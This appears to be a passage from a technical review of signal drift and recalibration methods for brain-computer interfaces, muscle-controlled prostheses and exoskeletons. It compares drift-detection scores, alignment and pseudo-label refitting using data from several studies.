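A lower offline R-squared does not show how well a user would cope, but Pun and colleagues had closed-loop data from T5 and T11, who had each used a fixed decoder for weeks or months. Both men took part where they live, but in research sessions with prescribed targets. T5 used a linear decoder, fitted on a single day, in six sessions over 28 days. T11, a 37-year-old who also has a spinal cord injury, used a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from one moment to the next. It was trained on 18 earlier sessions spread over 70 days, and he used it in 15 sessions over 142 days. Both systems corrected for shifted baselines throughout, so the declines mostly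 reflect other kinds of drift.

T5's angle error averaged 39.6° in his first three sessions, which all fell within a week, and 58.8° in the last three, which began on day 12. The replayed decoders had lost nearly half their R-squared when they were about 12 days old. This agreement is limited evidence, because both sets of data came from the same man.

T11's decoder stayed accurate for much longer. Its error averaged 26.8° up to day 93, then 88.4° from day 100 to day 142, close to the 90° expected from random movement. The decoder may have lasted because its training data already contained ten weeks of drift. But each decoder was used with only one man, so differences between the men, their electrodes or their tasks could also explain the result.

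Neither decline was steady. T11's control got worse and then recovered on day 93, a week before the long run of bad sessions began. T5's control recovered on day 28, when his signals had moved part of the way back to where they were on day 0. The two patterns of activity that best separated his intended directions on day 0 accounted for 42.2% of the variance that day, 2.9% at the lowest point and 11.3% on day 28. Recalibrating at fixed intervals would therefore interrupt some users whose control was still good and come too late for others.

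### A drift score that needs no targets in use

Pun and colleagues designed MINDFUL to detect such declines from the signals alone. It uses the Gaussian divergence formula given earlier to compare recent data with a reference set.

The reference set comes from the first session with the decoder, or the first two for T5, and includes only 20-millisecond bins with an angle error below 4°. Only this selection requires known targets. T11's system produces 384 numbers per bin and T5's produces 192. The researchers reduced these to five principal components, the combinations that vary most in the reference data. They added the decoder's velocity output for the same bin and the previous one, which makes nine numbers in all. They then moved a 60-second window through the later recordings one second at a time. At each step they computed the means and covariances of the nine numbers and the divergence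 from the reference.

Shorter windows gave a weaker relation to performance, because a few seconds of data largely reflect which way the user is moving. Windows longer than 60 seconds did not strengthen the relation and would only delay an alarm.

The researchers checked the score against the median angle error in the same minute. The table gives the Pearson correlations for different choices of input.

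| Input to the score | T11, 142 days | T5, 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Five components of the neural signal | 0.91 | 0.59 |
| Decoded velocity | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Decoded velocity, current and previous | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| All nine numbers | 0.93 | 0.72 |

The neural signal was the better guide for T11, while the decoder's output was better for T5. A designer could not have known this in advance, which is a good reason to use both.

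The score also tended to be higher when tuning differed more between sessions. Across pairs of sessions, the average divergence had a correlation of −0.81 with tuning similarity for T11 and −0.78 for T5. The drift in these two men was therefore detectable from the inputs, unlike the uniform rotation imagined earlier.

Pun and colleagues also replaced T11's reference set with about 16 minutes of his own web browsing from the first day, when there were no targets and nobody could select the moments of good control. The score still correlated highly with angle error. This suggests that users could supply a reference without prescribed trials, as long as control is good during the recording. But the researchers computed the later scores only during prescribed trials, where movements go equally often in all directions. When they restricted the reference set to a single direction, the correlation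 generally fell. Movement directions are also unbalanced in ordinary computer use, and the researchers expect that it may need longer windows or more careful data selection.

### From a correlation to an alarm

A correlation of 0.93 means the score accounts for about 86% of the variation in angle error, and 0.72 means about 52%. Neither correlation gives the recall or false-alarm rate at any threshold. The score's range also differs between people. With the neural components alone, it reached about 2.75 for T11 but only 0.9 for T5, so an alarm set at 1 would never have sounded for T5. Pun and colleagues suggest setting an initial threshold from each user's past data and a cut-off for acceptable angle error, then adjusting it based on the user's reports.

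Counting windows also overstates the amount of independent evidence. Neighbouring windows share 59 of their 60 seconds, and all of T11's data come from 145 minutes in 15 sessions. Most of his good sessions came before day 100 and his bad ones after it, so any quantity that differed between the two periods would correlate with his error, including the number of days since he started using the decoder. The brief recoveries are a harder test because elapsed time cannot predict them, but each person had only one. Two participants are too few to show how often the score would fail in others.

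The analysis was retrospective, so the score never triggered a recalibration and its errors never affected either man. Pun and colleagues propose using the score to trigger recalibration during live use, but leave testing this to future work. Such a trigger would have to ignore the momentary recording faults described earlier, which affected only 34 of T11's 1,840 trials but made the score jump.

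The trigger would also need a separate check for baseline drift. The researchers analysed signals whose averages the software had already corrected, so the score gives little information about the kind of drift that produced a bias of 0.79 in T5. They also tested the score only with fixed decoders. If a decoder keeps adapting, its inputs may move far from the reference while control stays good, and the score would raise false alarms. For adaptive decoders, Pun and colleagues suggest computing the score after the adaptation step or from the decoder's output alone.

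### Muscle signals from the skin

Users of a muscle-controlled hand take the electrodes off every night. In the 2024 experiment described earlier, Wang and colleagues found that moving the electrodes slightly degraded performance about as much as moving the arm. They cite work by Young and colleagues in which shifts of up to 2 centimetres along the muscle fibres led to error rates of 5–20%, while shifts across the fibres led to error rates of about 40%.

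The classifier recognised these changes 96% of the time when it used recordings of a single hand motion. It could not distinguish repeated attempts at that motion under the same conditions, so it was not just detecting differences between attempts. When the researchers pooled all seven motions, accuracy fell to 65%. A monitor in daily use would be closer to the pooled case, because the user's intended motion is unknown and the motion classifier that might identify it is the component being checked.

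*Surface EMG Statistical and Performance Analysis of Targeted-Muscle-Reinnervated (TMR) Transhumeral Prosthesis Users* (Wang, Hargrove and colleagues, 2022) analysed the calibration recordings of five prosthesis users with above-elbow amputations. Surgeons had rerouted the nerves that once served the missing limb into other muscles, where electrodes in the socket could pick up their activity. Over six to eight weeks, the participants calibrated their prostheses at home whenever they chose and in the laboratory when a therapist asked them to. Each calibration covered seven movements, including rest.

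A classifier fitted and tested within one calibration made errors on 6.3% of the home data and 7.6% of the laboratory data, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the researchers tested it on a different calibration, the error rate rose to 40.6% at home and 45.0% in the laboratory. Error rates were slightly lower at home in both tests, although researchers often suspect that laboratory testing makes a device look better than it is. The laboratory signals were stronger and more variable. Wang and colleagues suggest that participants concentrated harder in the laboratory, which may have made them push harder and tire sooner.

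An error rate above 40% probably overstates what these users experienced between calibrations. They could recalibrate after putting the prosthesis on, or when they noticed that control had worsened, so the recordings cluster around moments of change. The recordings also leave out any corrections users would have made after seeing the hand move. However, participants recorded while following prompts, and never while carrying a bag or reaching into a cupboard.

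### Electrodes inside the arm

Implanted electrodes stay in place. *A Novel Percutaneous Electrode Implant for Improving Robustness in Advanced Myoelectric Control* (Hahne, Farina and colleagues, 2016) compared them with surface electrodes in the same arm. One of the researchers, an able-bodied 46-year-old man, had four small titanium electrodes put through the skin of his forearm in a procedure similar to a cosmetic piercing. Gelled electrodes and the dry metal type used in prostheses sat directly beside them. All three types recorded at once while he followed cues on a screen, so the three controllers, one for each type, learned from the same movements.

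He then used each controller to steer a cursor, without knowing which one was active. By the second run of the first day, he reached about 90% of targets with all of them. The next day, with no refitting, his performance held steady with the implants but dropped substantially with both kinds of surface electrode, even though the researchers had marked the electrode positions on his skin. He could no longer reach some parts of the screen and overshot in others. In a second run that day, he did somewhat better with the surface electrodes, probably because he was learning to compensate. This comparison of electrodes is unusually clean, but it covers two days and one man, who helped to write the paper.

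*Long-term upper-extremity prosthetic control using regenerative peripheral nerve interfaces* (Vu, Vaskov and colleagues, 2023) reports the longest test of a single calibration. A regenerative peripheral nerve interface is a small muscle graft that surgeons wrap around the end of a cut nerve. The nerve grows into the graft, which then contracts when the user tries to move the missing fingers, turning a faint nerve signal into a much larger muscle signal. Surgeons implanted electrodes in these grafts and in the remaining forearm muscles of two people with below-elbow amputations.

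One of them, P2, calibrated a classifier for four hand postures (rest, fist, pinch and point) in under five minutes, with her arm resting on a table. Over the next 604 days, she used the unchanged classifier in 16 sessions to match the posture of a virtual hand on a screen, with her arm in four different positions. In every trial, she held the right posture for a second within the five-second limit. The classifier's output, checked every 50 milliseconds, was right 94.1% of the time with the arm raised and between 95.6% and 96.3% in the other positions, with no significant decline over the sessions. On days 590 and 611, she used the same controller, with an added command for opening the hand, to perform the movements of making coffee with a real prosthesis. The researchers counted errors on two measures, and she made one error on each in 125 movements.

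The strength of her muscle signals varied widely from day to day over this period, but the signals for different grips stayed distinct. Seeing the virtual hand probably helped her too. Results were less favourable with nine finger and wrist movements. Vu and colleagues tested three kinds of classifier on stored recordings from both participants, and average accuracy without refitting was between 66% and 81%. The accuracy of five of the six classifiers declined slowly but significantly over the sessions.

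The four-grip test was closed-loop, so the participant could see and correct mistakes, while the nine-movement test was offline. This may partly explain why performance stayed stable with four grips but not with nine movements. A closed-loop test with nine movements would settle this. Only P2 completed the long test, because the other participant left the trial before it began. Vu and colleagues cite an earlier study by Lukyanenko and colleagues, in which people with electrodes in their remaining forearm muscles controlled a virtual hand for up to ten months without recalibration. Long-term stability may not require the nerve grafts.

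Implanted electrodes do not prevent every kind of shift. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Jochumsen and colleagues in which changing arm position lowered accuracy by 12–16%, both with electrodes on the skin and with electrodes inside the muscle. Raising the arm changes how the muscles work together, wherever the electrodes are. P2's accuracy fell by only one or two percentage points, possibly because she had few grips to distinguish and could see the result.

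### Electrodes on the surface of the brain

Electrocorticography (ECoG) uses electrodes that lie on the brain without penetrating it. Each one picks up the summed activity of many thousands of neurons, so the loss or movement of a few should matter less. The signal is also less detailed, and Wilson and colleagues note that ECoG gives slower cursor control than electrodes inside the cortex.

*Stable speech BCI performance during slow progression of ALS* (Ouyang, Walmsley and colleagues, 2026) followed one man with slowly advancing ALS for 25 months after implantation. He repeated 12 syllables aloud in up to three sessions a week, and a neural network learned to identify them using signals from 60 electrodes over the speech area of his brain.

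His signals took about six months to settle. The rise in activity during speech, relative to rest, grew from 1.2 to 2.6 decibels in that time and then stayed at around 2. A network trained on data from the first six months identified 55.7% of later syllables, compared with 8.3% for guessing. Its accuracy fell by about 0.02 percentage points a day, or roughly 11 points over the 554 days of testing. A second network, trained on months 7 to 11, identified 65.9% over the following 14 months with no significant decline, although the signal-to-noise ratio was falling and the man's vowels were becoming less distinct.

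The age of a calibration may therefore matter less than when the researchers collected its data. The early network learned from signals that were still changing, and recalibrating once after they settled would have avoided much of the loss. The figures for T5's cursor show no apparent settled period, although the tasks and measures differ too much for a direct comparison.

The researchers ran the networks only on stored recordings. An accuracy of 66% on 12 syllables is more useful for measuring stability than for communicating. To limit drift, the researchers rescaled each trial by the half-second of activity before the prompt, but conversation has no such prompt. The man could also still speak, although strangers found him hard to understand. His slow decline is therefore limited evidence of what would happen to the signals of someone who needs the device because they have lost speech altogether.

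### Exoskeletons and unfamiliar movement

The main problems for an exoskeleton that relies on motion sensors are new wearers and unfamiliar movements, rather than drifting neurons or sweaty electrodes. Tourk and colleagues' network estimates gait phase, which has no meaning when someone squats or steps sideways. Other researchers estimate joint moments, the turning forces that muscles produce around the hip or knee. Joint moments exist in every posture and movement, so the controller doesn't need to recognise the activity first. In a laboratory, engineers calculate them using motion-capture cameras and force-measuring floor plates. A network can then learn to estimate them from wearable sensors.

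Molinaro, Kang and Young (2024), in *Estimating human joint moments unifies exoskeleton control, reducing user effort*, trained such a network on 24 people and ran it on a hip exoskeleton without calibrating it to the wearer. They tested it in 35 conditions, with speeds from 0.6 to 1.9 metres per second, slopes of up to 15° in either direction, and several stair heights. The results are closed-loop because the exoskeleton was assisting throughout. R-squared averaged 0.84. The typical error was about 20% smaller than when using the average moment curve for each type of walking, even though the researchers gave that comparison method the correct walking type and gait phase.

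Greater accuracy did not always save the wearer more energy. On level ground at 1.25 metres per second, ten people used 5.4% less energy with the learned controller than without the exoskeleton, but a preset torque curve from earlier research saved just as much. On a 5° ramp, the learned controller reduced energy use by 5.3% compared with the preset curve.

All of these conditions were forms of walking, apart from some standing. In *Task-agnostic exoskeleton control via biological joint moment estimation*, Molinaro, Scherpereel and colleagues (2024) recorded 15 healthy people doing a much wider range of 28 activities, including running, lunging, lifting weights and playing tug of war. They trained a network to estimate hip and knee moments on 19 of the activities and tested it online with ten people whose data were not used in training. On the nine activities left out, R-squared averaged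 0.83 at the hip and 0.85 at the knee, about the same as for all 28 together.

That result somewhat overstates how well the network handles new activities, because of how the researchers chose the nine. They started with level walking and kept adding whichever activity most improved estimates across the whole set, then stopped when the error was within 5% of what all 28 would give. This left out the nine activities that the network could already handle without their data. Three people therefore also tried eight activities that had played no part in the selection, including burpees, a mimed basketball layup and walking on a treadmill whose two belts ran at different speeds. Depending on the activity, R-squared ranged from 0.24 to 0.92 for the hip and from 0.32 to 0.91 for the knee. The network handled the more ordinary movements. In the most extreme ones, the torque was still in the right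 direction, but its size and timing were less accurate. One difficulty with burpees is that the hands take some of the body's weight, which nobody had done in the training data.

The wearer feels only part of such an error because the exoskeleton applies 20% of the estimated moment at the hip and 15% at the knee. The motors also cannot exceed 15 newton-metres. These limits reduce the harm from a bad estimate but do not detect one. Tourk and colleagues cite the hip value of 0.24 as a reason for adding a monitor.

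The selection procedure found that, after level walking, the most useful addition was a set of static standing poses, from which the network could learn that standing upright takes almost no moment. Strenuous movements such as jumping and sharp changes of direction were the next most useful, probably because they cover the extremes of how the body moves. *Optimizing Locomotor Task Sets in Biological Joint Moment Estimation* (2024) reports a similar pattern for the hip. A small set of tasks, chosen to represent different clusters of movement, trained a network about as well as the full set did, and significantly better than repetitive tasks such as walking alone. A manufacturer might therefore gain more from recording a few unusual movements than from recording many more hours of treadmill walking.

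Switching to a new device can also cause a shift, because its sensors may sit elsewhere on the leg. *A Unified Kinematic Representation Enables Reusable Biological Joint Moment Estimation* (2026) describes networks that use joint movements as input instead of raw sensor readings. The researchers trained them entirely on public biomechanics data and ran them, without refitting, on a hip exoskeleton, a knee exoskeleton and a set of body-worn motion sensors. In principle, any device that measures the joint's movement can use the same network.

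The new wearers in these experiments differed from the training participants in size and walking style, but a person who has had a stroke may differ much more. That person's ordinary walking could be as far from the network's training data as a burpee. Molinaro, Scherpereel and colleagues point to an ankle exoskeleton by Gasparri and colleagues that saved energy for people with cerebral palsy. That device also used estimated joint moments, but it calculated them from a simple curve fitted to foot-pressure readings. Its success makes the general approach more credible for disabled wearers, but does not show how the deep networks would perform on their movements.

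## Recalibration methods compared on recordings, simulated users and people

Cursor decoders need refitting far more often than exoskeleton networks, and each refit with prescribed targets interrupts the user. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to refit a decoder while the user does other things.

### Four ways to refit a decoder

Supervised recalibration repeats the original calibration with prescribed targets. It can correct for any change in tuning, as long as the signals still contain enough information about direction.

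Correcting the means stops shifted baselines from steadily pushing the cursor, but it does not change the decoder's weights. In live tests with T5, Wilson and colleagues corrected the means continuously. They also began each session with 30 seconds of rest and set the decoder's offset so that the cursor stayed still, on average, while he relaxed.

Alignment keeps the old decoder and transforms the new signals to suit it. Neurons do not vary independently. Their activity follows a small number of shared patterns, which may keep their relation to movement even when the electrodes pick up different neurons. Degenhart, Bishop and colleagues (2020), in *Stabilization of a brain-computer interface via the alignment of low-dimensional spaces*, introduced factor-analysis stabilization. It summarises each day's activity with a few factors (six in T5's live tests) and a matrix L that lists how strongly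 each channel follows each factor. The software picks the channels whose entries have changed least and finds the rotation O that best matches the new matrix to the old one:

O = argmin ‖L_old − L_new O‖, with OᵀO = I

The old decoder then receives the rotated factors. In monkeys, this restored good control over several days and sometimes did better than supervised recalibration.

Two later methods use neural networks. ADAN, an adversarial network, trains one part to transform the new signals so that they resemble the old ones, and another to tell the two apart. NoMAD uses a recurrent network to model how neural activity changes over time, then adjusts the new signals to follow the same dynamics.

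Alignment can go wrong when the data are symmetrical. If a user aims equally often in all directions, the activity may form a ring in the space of factors, and a ring looks the same after any rotation. Factor-analysis stabilization relies on unchanged channels to identify the right rotation, and Wilson and colleagues suspect that it fails when too few of them remain. Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Neural Decoding Across Sessions via Task-Conditioned Latent Alignment for Brain-Machine Interfaces*, remove the ambiguity by aligning the signals separately for each target. Across 1,356 pairs of monkey sessions, R-squared averaged 0.371 and was negative for only 6.8% of pairs. But their software must know each trial's target, which in a reaching task is nearly all the information supervised recalibration needs.

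The last approach refits the decoder on pseudo-labels, which are guesses at what the user intended. An early version, retrospective target inference, waits until the user selects something. It assumes the cursor was on the target at that moment and labels the preceding seconds as movement towards that point. Wilson and colleagues cite earlier work in which this method kept one person's cursor control stable for 30 days. Because it depends on selections, the method learns little while the user reads a page or hovers over a menu.

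### How PRI-T infers a target

Wilson and colleagues' method, probabilistic retrospective inference of targets (PRI-T), uses the cursor's whole path to infer targets. It uses a hidden Markov model, which estimates a sequence of unseen states from noisy observations. Here the unseen state is the target's location, and the observations are the cursor's position and velocity every 20 milliseconds.

1. Divide the screen into a grid of 20 by 20 squares, any of which may contain the target.
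2. Assume that the target stays in its square from one step to the next with a probability of 0.999, and otherwise jumps to any of the other 399 with equal probability. Staying is then about 400,000 times as likely as a jump to one particular square, so the inferred target moves only when the cursor's path gives strong evidence for it.
3. Score each square by how closely the cursor's movement points towards it. The score comes from a von Mises distribution, a bell curve for angles, centred on the straight line to the square. Its concentration depends on the distance d to the square:

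   κ(d) = κ₀ / (1 + exp(−β(d − d₀)))

   When the square is far away, κ is close to its maximum κ₀, and movement in another direction counts heavily against it. Close to the square κ is small, because a tiny change in position can produce a large change in angle.
4. Compute the most likely sequence of squares for the whole recording, along with pₜ, the probability of the likeliest square at each step.
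5. Use the line from the cursor to the inferred square as the pseudo-label ŷₜ, and fit new weights by least squares:

   D_new = argmin Σ pₜ² ‖ŷₜ − D xₜ‖²

Here xₜ is the list of firing rates. Squaring the probability gives confident guesses more weight, so a pseudo-label with p = 0.9 counts nine times as much as one with p = 0.3. The model uses later movement as well as earlier movement, so the end of a path can supply the label for its beginning.

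### Replaying old sessions

Wilson and colleagues first tested the methods on the five years of recordings from T5. For each pair of sessions, they fitted a decoder to the earlier session, recalibrated it on half of the later one and tested it on the other half. They scored performance by the squared correlation between decoded and intended movement, which ignores errors of offset and scale.

The main comparison included only the 239 pairs in which correcting the means gave a score of at least 0.15. Correcting the means reached a median of 78% of the score from supervised recalibration, while factor-analysis stabilization, ADAN and PRI-T each reached between 89% and 91%. Averaging the outputs of PRI-T and factor-analysis stabilization raised the median to 96%, which suggests that the two methods make partly different errors.

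The selection removed many of the pairs that were furthest apart in time, on which every method tends to fail. In a wider set of pairs, all three methods performed worse as the angle between the two sessions' decoder weights grew, and they seemed to fail completely beyond about 90°. T5's median angle was already 71° after one to two weeks, so a single refit that starts from an old decoder would not keep his decoder working for long.

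### Sixty simulated days

The researchers reasoned that many small corrections might succeed where one large correction failed. Testing this on people would take daily sessions over a long period, so they built a simulated user. It receives the cursor's position after a 200-millisecond delay, estimates the present position from its own recent commands, and pushes towards the target. Simulated channels turn each push into noisy firing rates. The researchers matched the signal quality to T5's and multiplied the cosine of the tuning angle by 0.91 each day. The angle reaches about 59° after one week and 75° after two, and almost none of the original tuning remains after 60 days.

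On each simulated day, the researchers gave every method 400 seconds of cursor use for its refit, set the best cursor speed, and measured the time per target, with a limit of 10 seconds. They ran each method 200 times. The table gives the mean times on day 60, in seconds.

| Method | Starting again from day 0 | Updating the previous day's version |
|---|---|---|
| PRI-T | 7.91 | 1.50 |
| Retrospective target inference | 8.37 | 1.78 |
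| Factor-analysis stabilization | 8.58 | about 3 |

A fixed decoder took 9.57 seconds, so most of its trials probably ran out of time. Daily supervised recalibration took 1.54 seconds, and the small difference from daily PRI-T was not statistically significant. Update frequency mattered more than the choice of method. Even PRI-T took 7.91 seconds when it had to correct for all the change since day 0 in one update.

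Daily updating helped alignment less because alignment's errors add up. To get from day 60 back to day 0, the software combines 60 small rotations, each with its own error. If the errors were independent and typically 5°, the combined error would be about 5° × √60, or 39°. The procedure does not reveal this error, because each day's signals still match the previous day's as well as before. Pseudo-labels refer to places on the screen, so each refit can remove old errors. Wilson and colleagues checked this by letting alignment run until the decoder was at least 70° off, then continuing for five days with each method. More data at best stopped alignment from adding new errors, whereas both pseudo-label methods reduced the error far below its starting value.

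When the researchers weakened the neural signals in the simulation, the simulated user selected fewer targets, so retrospective target inference had too few pseudo-labels to learn from. PRI-T was less affected because it also uses movement that ends without a selection. This happened only when signal strength fell below half of T5's typical level, so it matters mostly for people with poorer recordings.

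The simulated user was an easy case in some ways. It always aimed at a target and used the device every day. Its signals also drifted by the same amount each day, because the researchers expect future implants with many more electrodes to behave that way.

### A month with T5

The live test took place in the same six sessions over 28 days as the fixed-decoder results described earlier. T5 moved the cursor to randomly placed targets and held it on each for half a second. He used three decoders in alternating four-minute blocks: a fixed one with corrected means, one with factor-analysis stabilization and one with PRI-T. After each block the software updated that method's decoder, and each later session started with the versions from the end of the previous one. The PRI-T decoder had no supervised refit after the first day.

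PRI-T gave the shortest trial times both at the start of the month and towards the end, and its lead was largest when T5's tuning differed most from day 0. Results with factor-analysis stabilization varied a lot and were often no better than the fixed decoder's, for example on day 12. The fixed decoder's average time fell from 6.83 seconds on day 14 to 3.61 seconds on day 28, when T5's signals had moved partly back towards their original state. In a separate test without cursor feedback on day 28, PRI-T and factor-analysis stabilization performed about equally.

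This shows that a paralysed person can keep control for a month without supervised recalibration, even with a gap of two weeks between sessions. It is less convincing as a comparison of methods, because PRI-T started each session from its latest version, while factor-analysis stabilization always aligned to day 0. In the simulation, that difference alone determined whether control was good or nearly useless. Wilson and colleagues also acknowledge that switching decoders every few minutes may have kept T5's brain activity from settling into a form that suited the aligned decoder. The reported times leave out the first minute with each decoder in a session because the software was still removing a strong bias, but a home user would have to sit through that minute.

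Prescribed targets also suit PRI-T, since the user is nearly always heading for one. To test whether it could learn from ordinary use, the researchers used recordings of T11 writing emails, browsing and reading e-books on three days. They refitted linear decoders on pseudo-labels from these recordings and tested them offline on prescribed trials. With less than about 20 minutes of data, PRI-T generally beat retrospective target inference. More data narrowed the gap to supervised recalibration but did not close it. The researchers had chosen days on which T11's control was good, so the pseudo-labels came from a cursor that mostly went where he wanted. Pseudo-labels from a user whose decoder had already failed would be much worse.

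### Why replay and live use disagree

On replayed recordings, PRI-T failed when tuning changed a lot and scored about the same as alignment when it changed less. With a simulated user, it recovered from a decoder that was 70° off, and with participant T5 it beat alignment. Wilson and colleagues attribute the difference to how users respond when they see the cursor go wrong.

If a decoder turns every command by 60°, a user who keeps aiming at the target will see the cursor curve away, but it still gets closer at v cos 60°, or half its speed. It spirals in and arrives after travelling twice the direct distance. Once the cursor stops there, the software has good evidence of where the target was and can relabel the movement that led to it. When a recording is replayed, nobody corrects the 60° error, so the decoded velocities never point to the right place.

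Replay therefore underrates pseudo-label methods when control is poor but still usable. It does not underrate alignment in the same way, because alignment does not use the cursor's final position. In live use, the user has to reach some targets before the software can learn from them. With the 90° rotation described earlier, the cursor would only circle the target without reaching it.

### When the user does the correcting

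Sometimes the user's corrections make a refit unnecessary. Hwang, Hahne and Müller (2017) tested this with muscle signals in *Real-time robustness evaluation of regression based myoelectric control against arm position change*. Thirteen able-bodied people wore a stretchable sleeve with 16 electrodes on the forearm and steered a cursor with two wrist movements. The researchers fitted a linear controller in each of three arm positions. Participants then used every controller in every position without knowing which one was active.

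Offline accuracy was significantly lower in arm positions where the researchers had not fitted the controller. In live use, participants still reached over 90% of targets, and the change of position caused no significant loss on six of the seven measures. The seventh, muscle effort, differed between positions for only two of the controllers. Participants may have exerted themselves more to compensate, although muscles also work differently in another posture. Offline accuracy was generally a poor guide to live performance. When the arm position had changed, only 3 of 42 correlations between the two were significant.

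Participants coped less well when the sleeve was taken off and put back on, which moved the electrodes by 1.2 centimetres on average. Performance fell significantly on all seven measures. Participants recovered much of the loss after one more run of 16 targets, but the rest remained for the 11 runs that followed. For one participant, the cursor's route was 62% efficient in the second run of the day, 41% in the first run after the sleeve went back on, and 46% in the next. The distance the electrodes moved did not predict how much control a participant lost.

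A prosthesis user who removes the device every night would therefore need a quick recalibration each morning more than a separate one for each arm position. This conclusion is tentative because participants moved a cursor and did not wear a prosthesis, whose weight would load the arm. The researchers also tested a man born without a right hand but excluded him from the statistics.

Hwang and colleagues also tried the standard remedy for changes in arm position, fitting the controller on data from all three positions. This removed the offline loss, so an engineer who looked only at recordings would have thought the extra data worth collecting. But it brought no benefit in live use, because participants were already compensating for the changes in position.

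### Alignment in other brains

T5 may be an unfavourable case for alignment. *Stabilizing brain-computer interfaces through alignment of latent dynamics* (2025) reports that NoMAD decoded monkeys' movements accurately for weeks to months without supervised recalibration. *Using adversarial networks to extend brain computer interface decoding accuracy over time* found that ADAN and two other aligners performed well even when monkeys reached for targets in unpredictable places. *Neural subspaces of imagined movements in parietal cortex remain stable* (Bashford, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2024) aligned recordings from two people who imagined reaching outwards from a central point. The shared patterns remained stable over 1,106 days in one and 871 in the other. However, the electrodes were in parietal cortex, and the alignment method, canonical correlation analysis, needs matching trials from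 both days, which ordinary computer use doesn't provide.

*From monkeys to humans* extends alignment across days to alignment across individuals. A paralysed person cannot produce the muscle activity needed to fit a decoder of muscle signals, so the paper proposes fitting the decoder on a monkey and aligning the person's neural patterns to the monkey's.

NoMAD improved decoding on two monkey datasets from a public benchmark but not on a human one. *SPINT* (Le, Fang and colleagues, 2025) reports the comparison, with scores computed on hidden test data. For a monkey that reached for and handled objects, a linear decoder from an earlier session had an R-squared of 0.34, and NoMAD raised it to 0.49. For a monkey's finger movements, NoMAD raised R-squared from 0.06 to 0.20. For a person attempting to control a robot arm, the old decoder scored 0.16 and NoMAD 0.13. There was little room for improvement,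 since the same type of linear decoder reached only 0.21 even with labelled data from the test days. The results are offline and cover only a few days, but they are a reason not to assume that months of stability in monkeys will carry over to people.

### Training on one's own output

Self-training has an obvious danger. Suppose the software used the decoder's raw output Dx as the pseudo-label. The refit would then minimise

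Σ ‖Dx − D′x‖²

which is zero when D′ = D. The new decoder would equal the old one, with every error intact. Self-training can help only if something other than the decoder improves the labels. For PRI-T, that is the assumption that people head for fixed places on a screen, together with the corrections they make on the way.

When the assumption is wrong, the refit can make control worse. For example, a shifted baseline might push the cursor to the right while the user reads an email. The model may infer a target at the right-hand edge, and the regression is then fitted to treat the user's resting activity as an attempt to move right. The next time the user reads, the cursor drifts right again, which seems to confirm the inferred target. Correcting the means first makes this less likely. For T11's ordinary computer use, Wilson and colleagues also scaled the pseudo-labels by the cursor's speed,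 so that moments with little movement had less influence on the fit.

PRI-T's confidence weights are a weaker safeguard, because they come from the same model as the guesses and can be high when the model is wrong. The weights improved results on T5's recordings but worsened them on T11's. In the simulation, most runs with either pseudo-label method ended well. But the times for retrospective target inference had a standard deviation of 1.41 seconds, compared with 0.19 for PRI-T, which suggests that control broke down in a few of the runs with retrospective target inference.

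Lemmel, Wendel Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift*, get their outside information from sensors that still work. Their controller is an ensemble of recurrent networks, each of which receives a different random selection of the sensors. Every network proposes an action and a variance that expresses its uncertainty. The software combines the proposals one at a time, moving the consensus towards each new one by the fraction

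k = σ̄² / (σ̄² + σₙ²)

where σ̄² is the variance of the consensus so far and σₙ² that of the new proposal. If these are 1 and 9, the consensus moves a tenth of the way. The result serves as the pseudo-label for all the networks, which update after every step.

In a simulation of a four-legged robot, an offset in one joint sensor stopped the robot from walking. Ensembles whose networks each received 50% or 70% of the sensors returned close to their original performance over 100 episodes of practice. An ensemble whose networks all received every sensor did not recover, because the fault affected all of them and their consensus was no better than their separate outputs. No ensemble recovered without the updates made during practice. When another sensor failed completely, recovery was only partial.

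The method relies on two assumptions that may not hold for an assistive device. The first is that networks with corrupted inputs give outputs with high uncertainty, but networks can be wrong about unfamiliar inputs even when their uncertainty is low. The second is that some networks still have good sensors. This might be true when a sensor on an exoskeleton fails, but not when most of an electrode array drifts. Lemmel and colleagues have not tested the method with faults in several sensors at once or on a physical robot. A simulated robot can also fall over for 100 episodes while it relearns to walk, which would be unacceptable for a person wearing an exoskeleton.

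Using true labels avoids the problem. In *EDAPT*, Haxel, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) tested frequent refitting on nine datasets of EEG recorded while people imagined movements, watched for a particular flash or looked at flickering lights. They trained a network on other people's recordings, then had it classify the user's trials one by one. After each trial, the software revealed the correct answer and updated the network on the most recent trials. Accuracy rose for nearly everyone. On one imagined-movement dataset, four types of network improved from 71–85% to 79–88%. Alignment without labels was unreliable on its own. It raised one network's accuracy from 71% to 75% on the same dataset but lowered another's from 87% to 83% on a dataset of flashes.

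An update usually took less than 200 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card, so computing time is no obstacle, but obtaining labels is. With a recording, the software can look up the right answer after every trial. In daily use it has to get that answer from the user, for instance when they confirm or delete a letter. Such answers will be less frequent and less reliable than those in this test.

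### Larger and pretrained decoders

Refitting would matter much less if a decoder could cope with drift from the start. The best evidence that this is possible is T11's recurrent network, which kept working for about three months after training on ten weeks of earlier sessions. Le and colleagues object that such decoders need months of labelled data from the user, so much of the calibration still happens, but earlier.

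Making a network larger does not by itself make it more robust. In Le and colleagues' tests, a recurrent network fitted on a single session beat the linear decoder when both had labelled data from the test days. Without such data, the recurrent network's R-squared for the monkey that handled objects was −0.60, compared with 0.34 for the linear decoder. The network had presumably learned details of its training session that no longer applied.

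Their own decoder, SPINT, is meant to work with whichever neurons the electrodes happen to record. An ordinary decoder has one weight per channel and fails when a channel picks up a different neuron. SPINT instead computes an identity for each neuron from a few unlabelled trials at the start of a session:

Eᵢ = ψ(mean of φ(Xᵢ) over the trials)

Here Xᵢ is the neuron's activity in one trial, and φ and ψ are small networks that every neuron shares. The decoder adds Eᵢ to the neuron's current activity and combines all neurons by attention, a weighted sum that does not depend on their order or number. During training, the software removes a random share of neurons so the decoder cannot rely on particular ones.

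SPINT scored 0.66 and 0.26 on the two monkey datasets and 0.29 on the human one, better than NoMAD each time and without any change to its weights. It still needs those first trials, and it could not detect the uniform rotation of tuning described earlier. On the human data, a pretrained network called NDT2 scored much higher, 0.52, after a refit on a few trials from each test session labelled with what the user intended, which SPINT is designed to do without.

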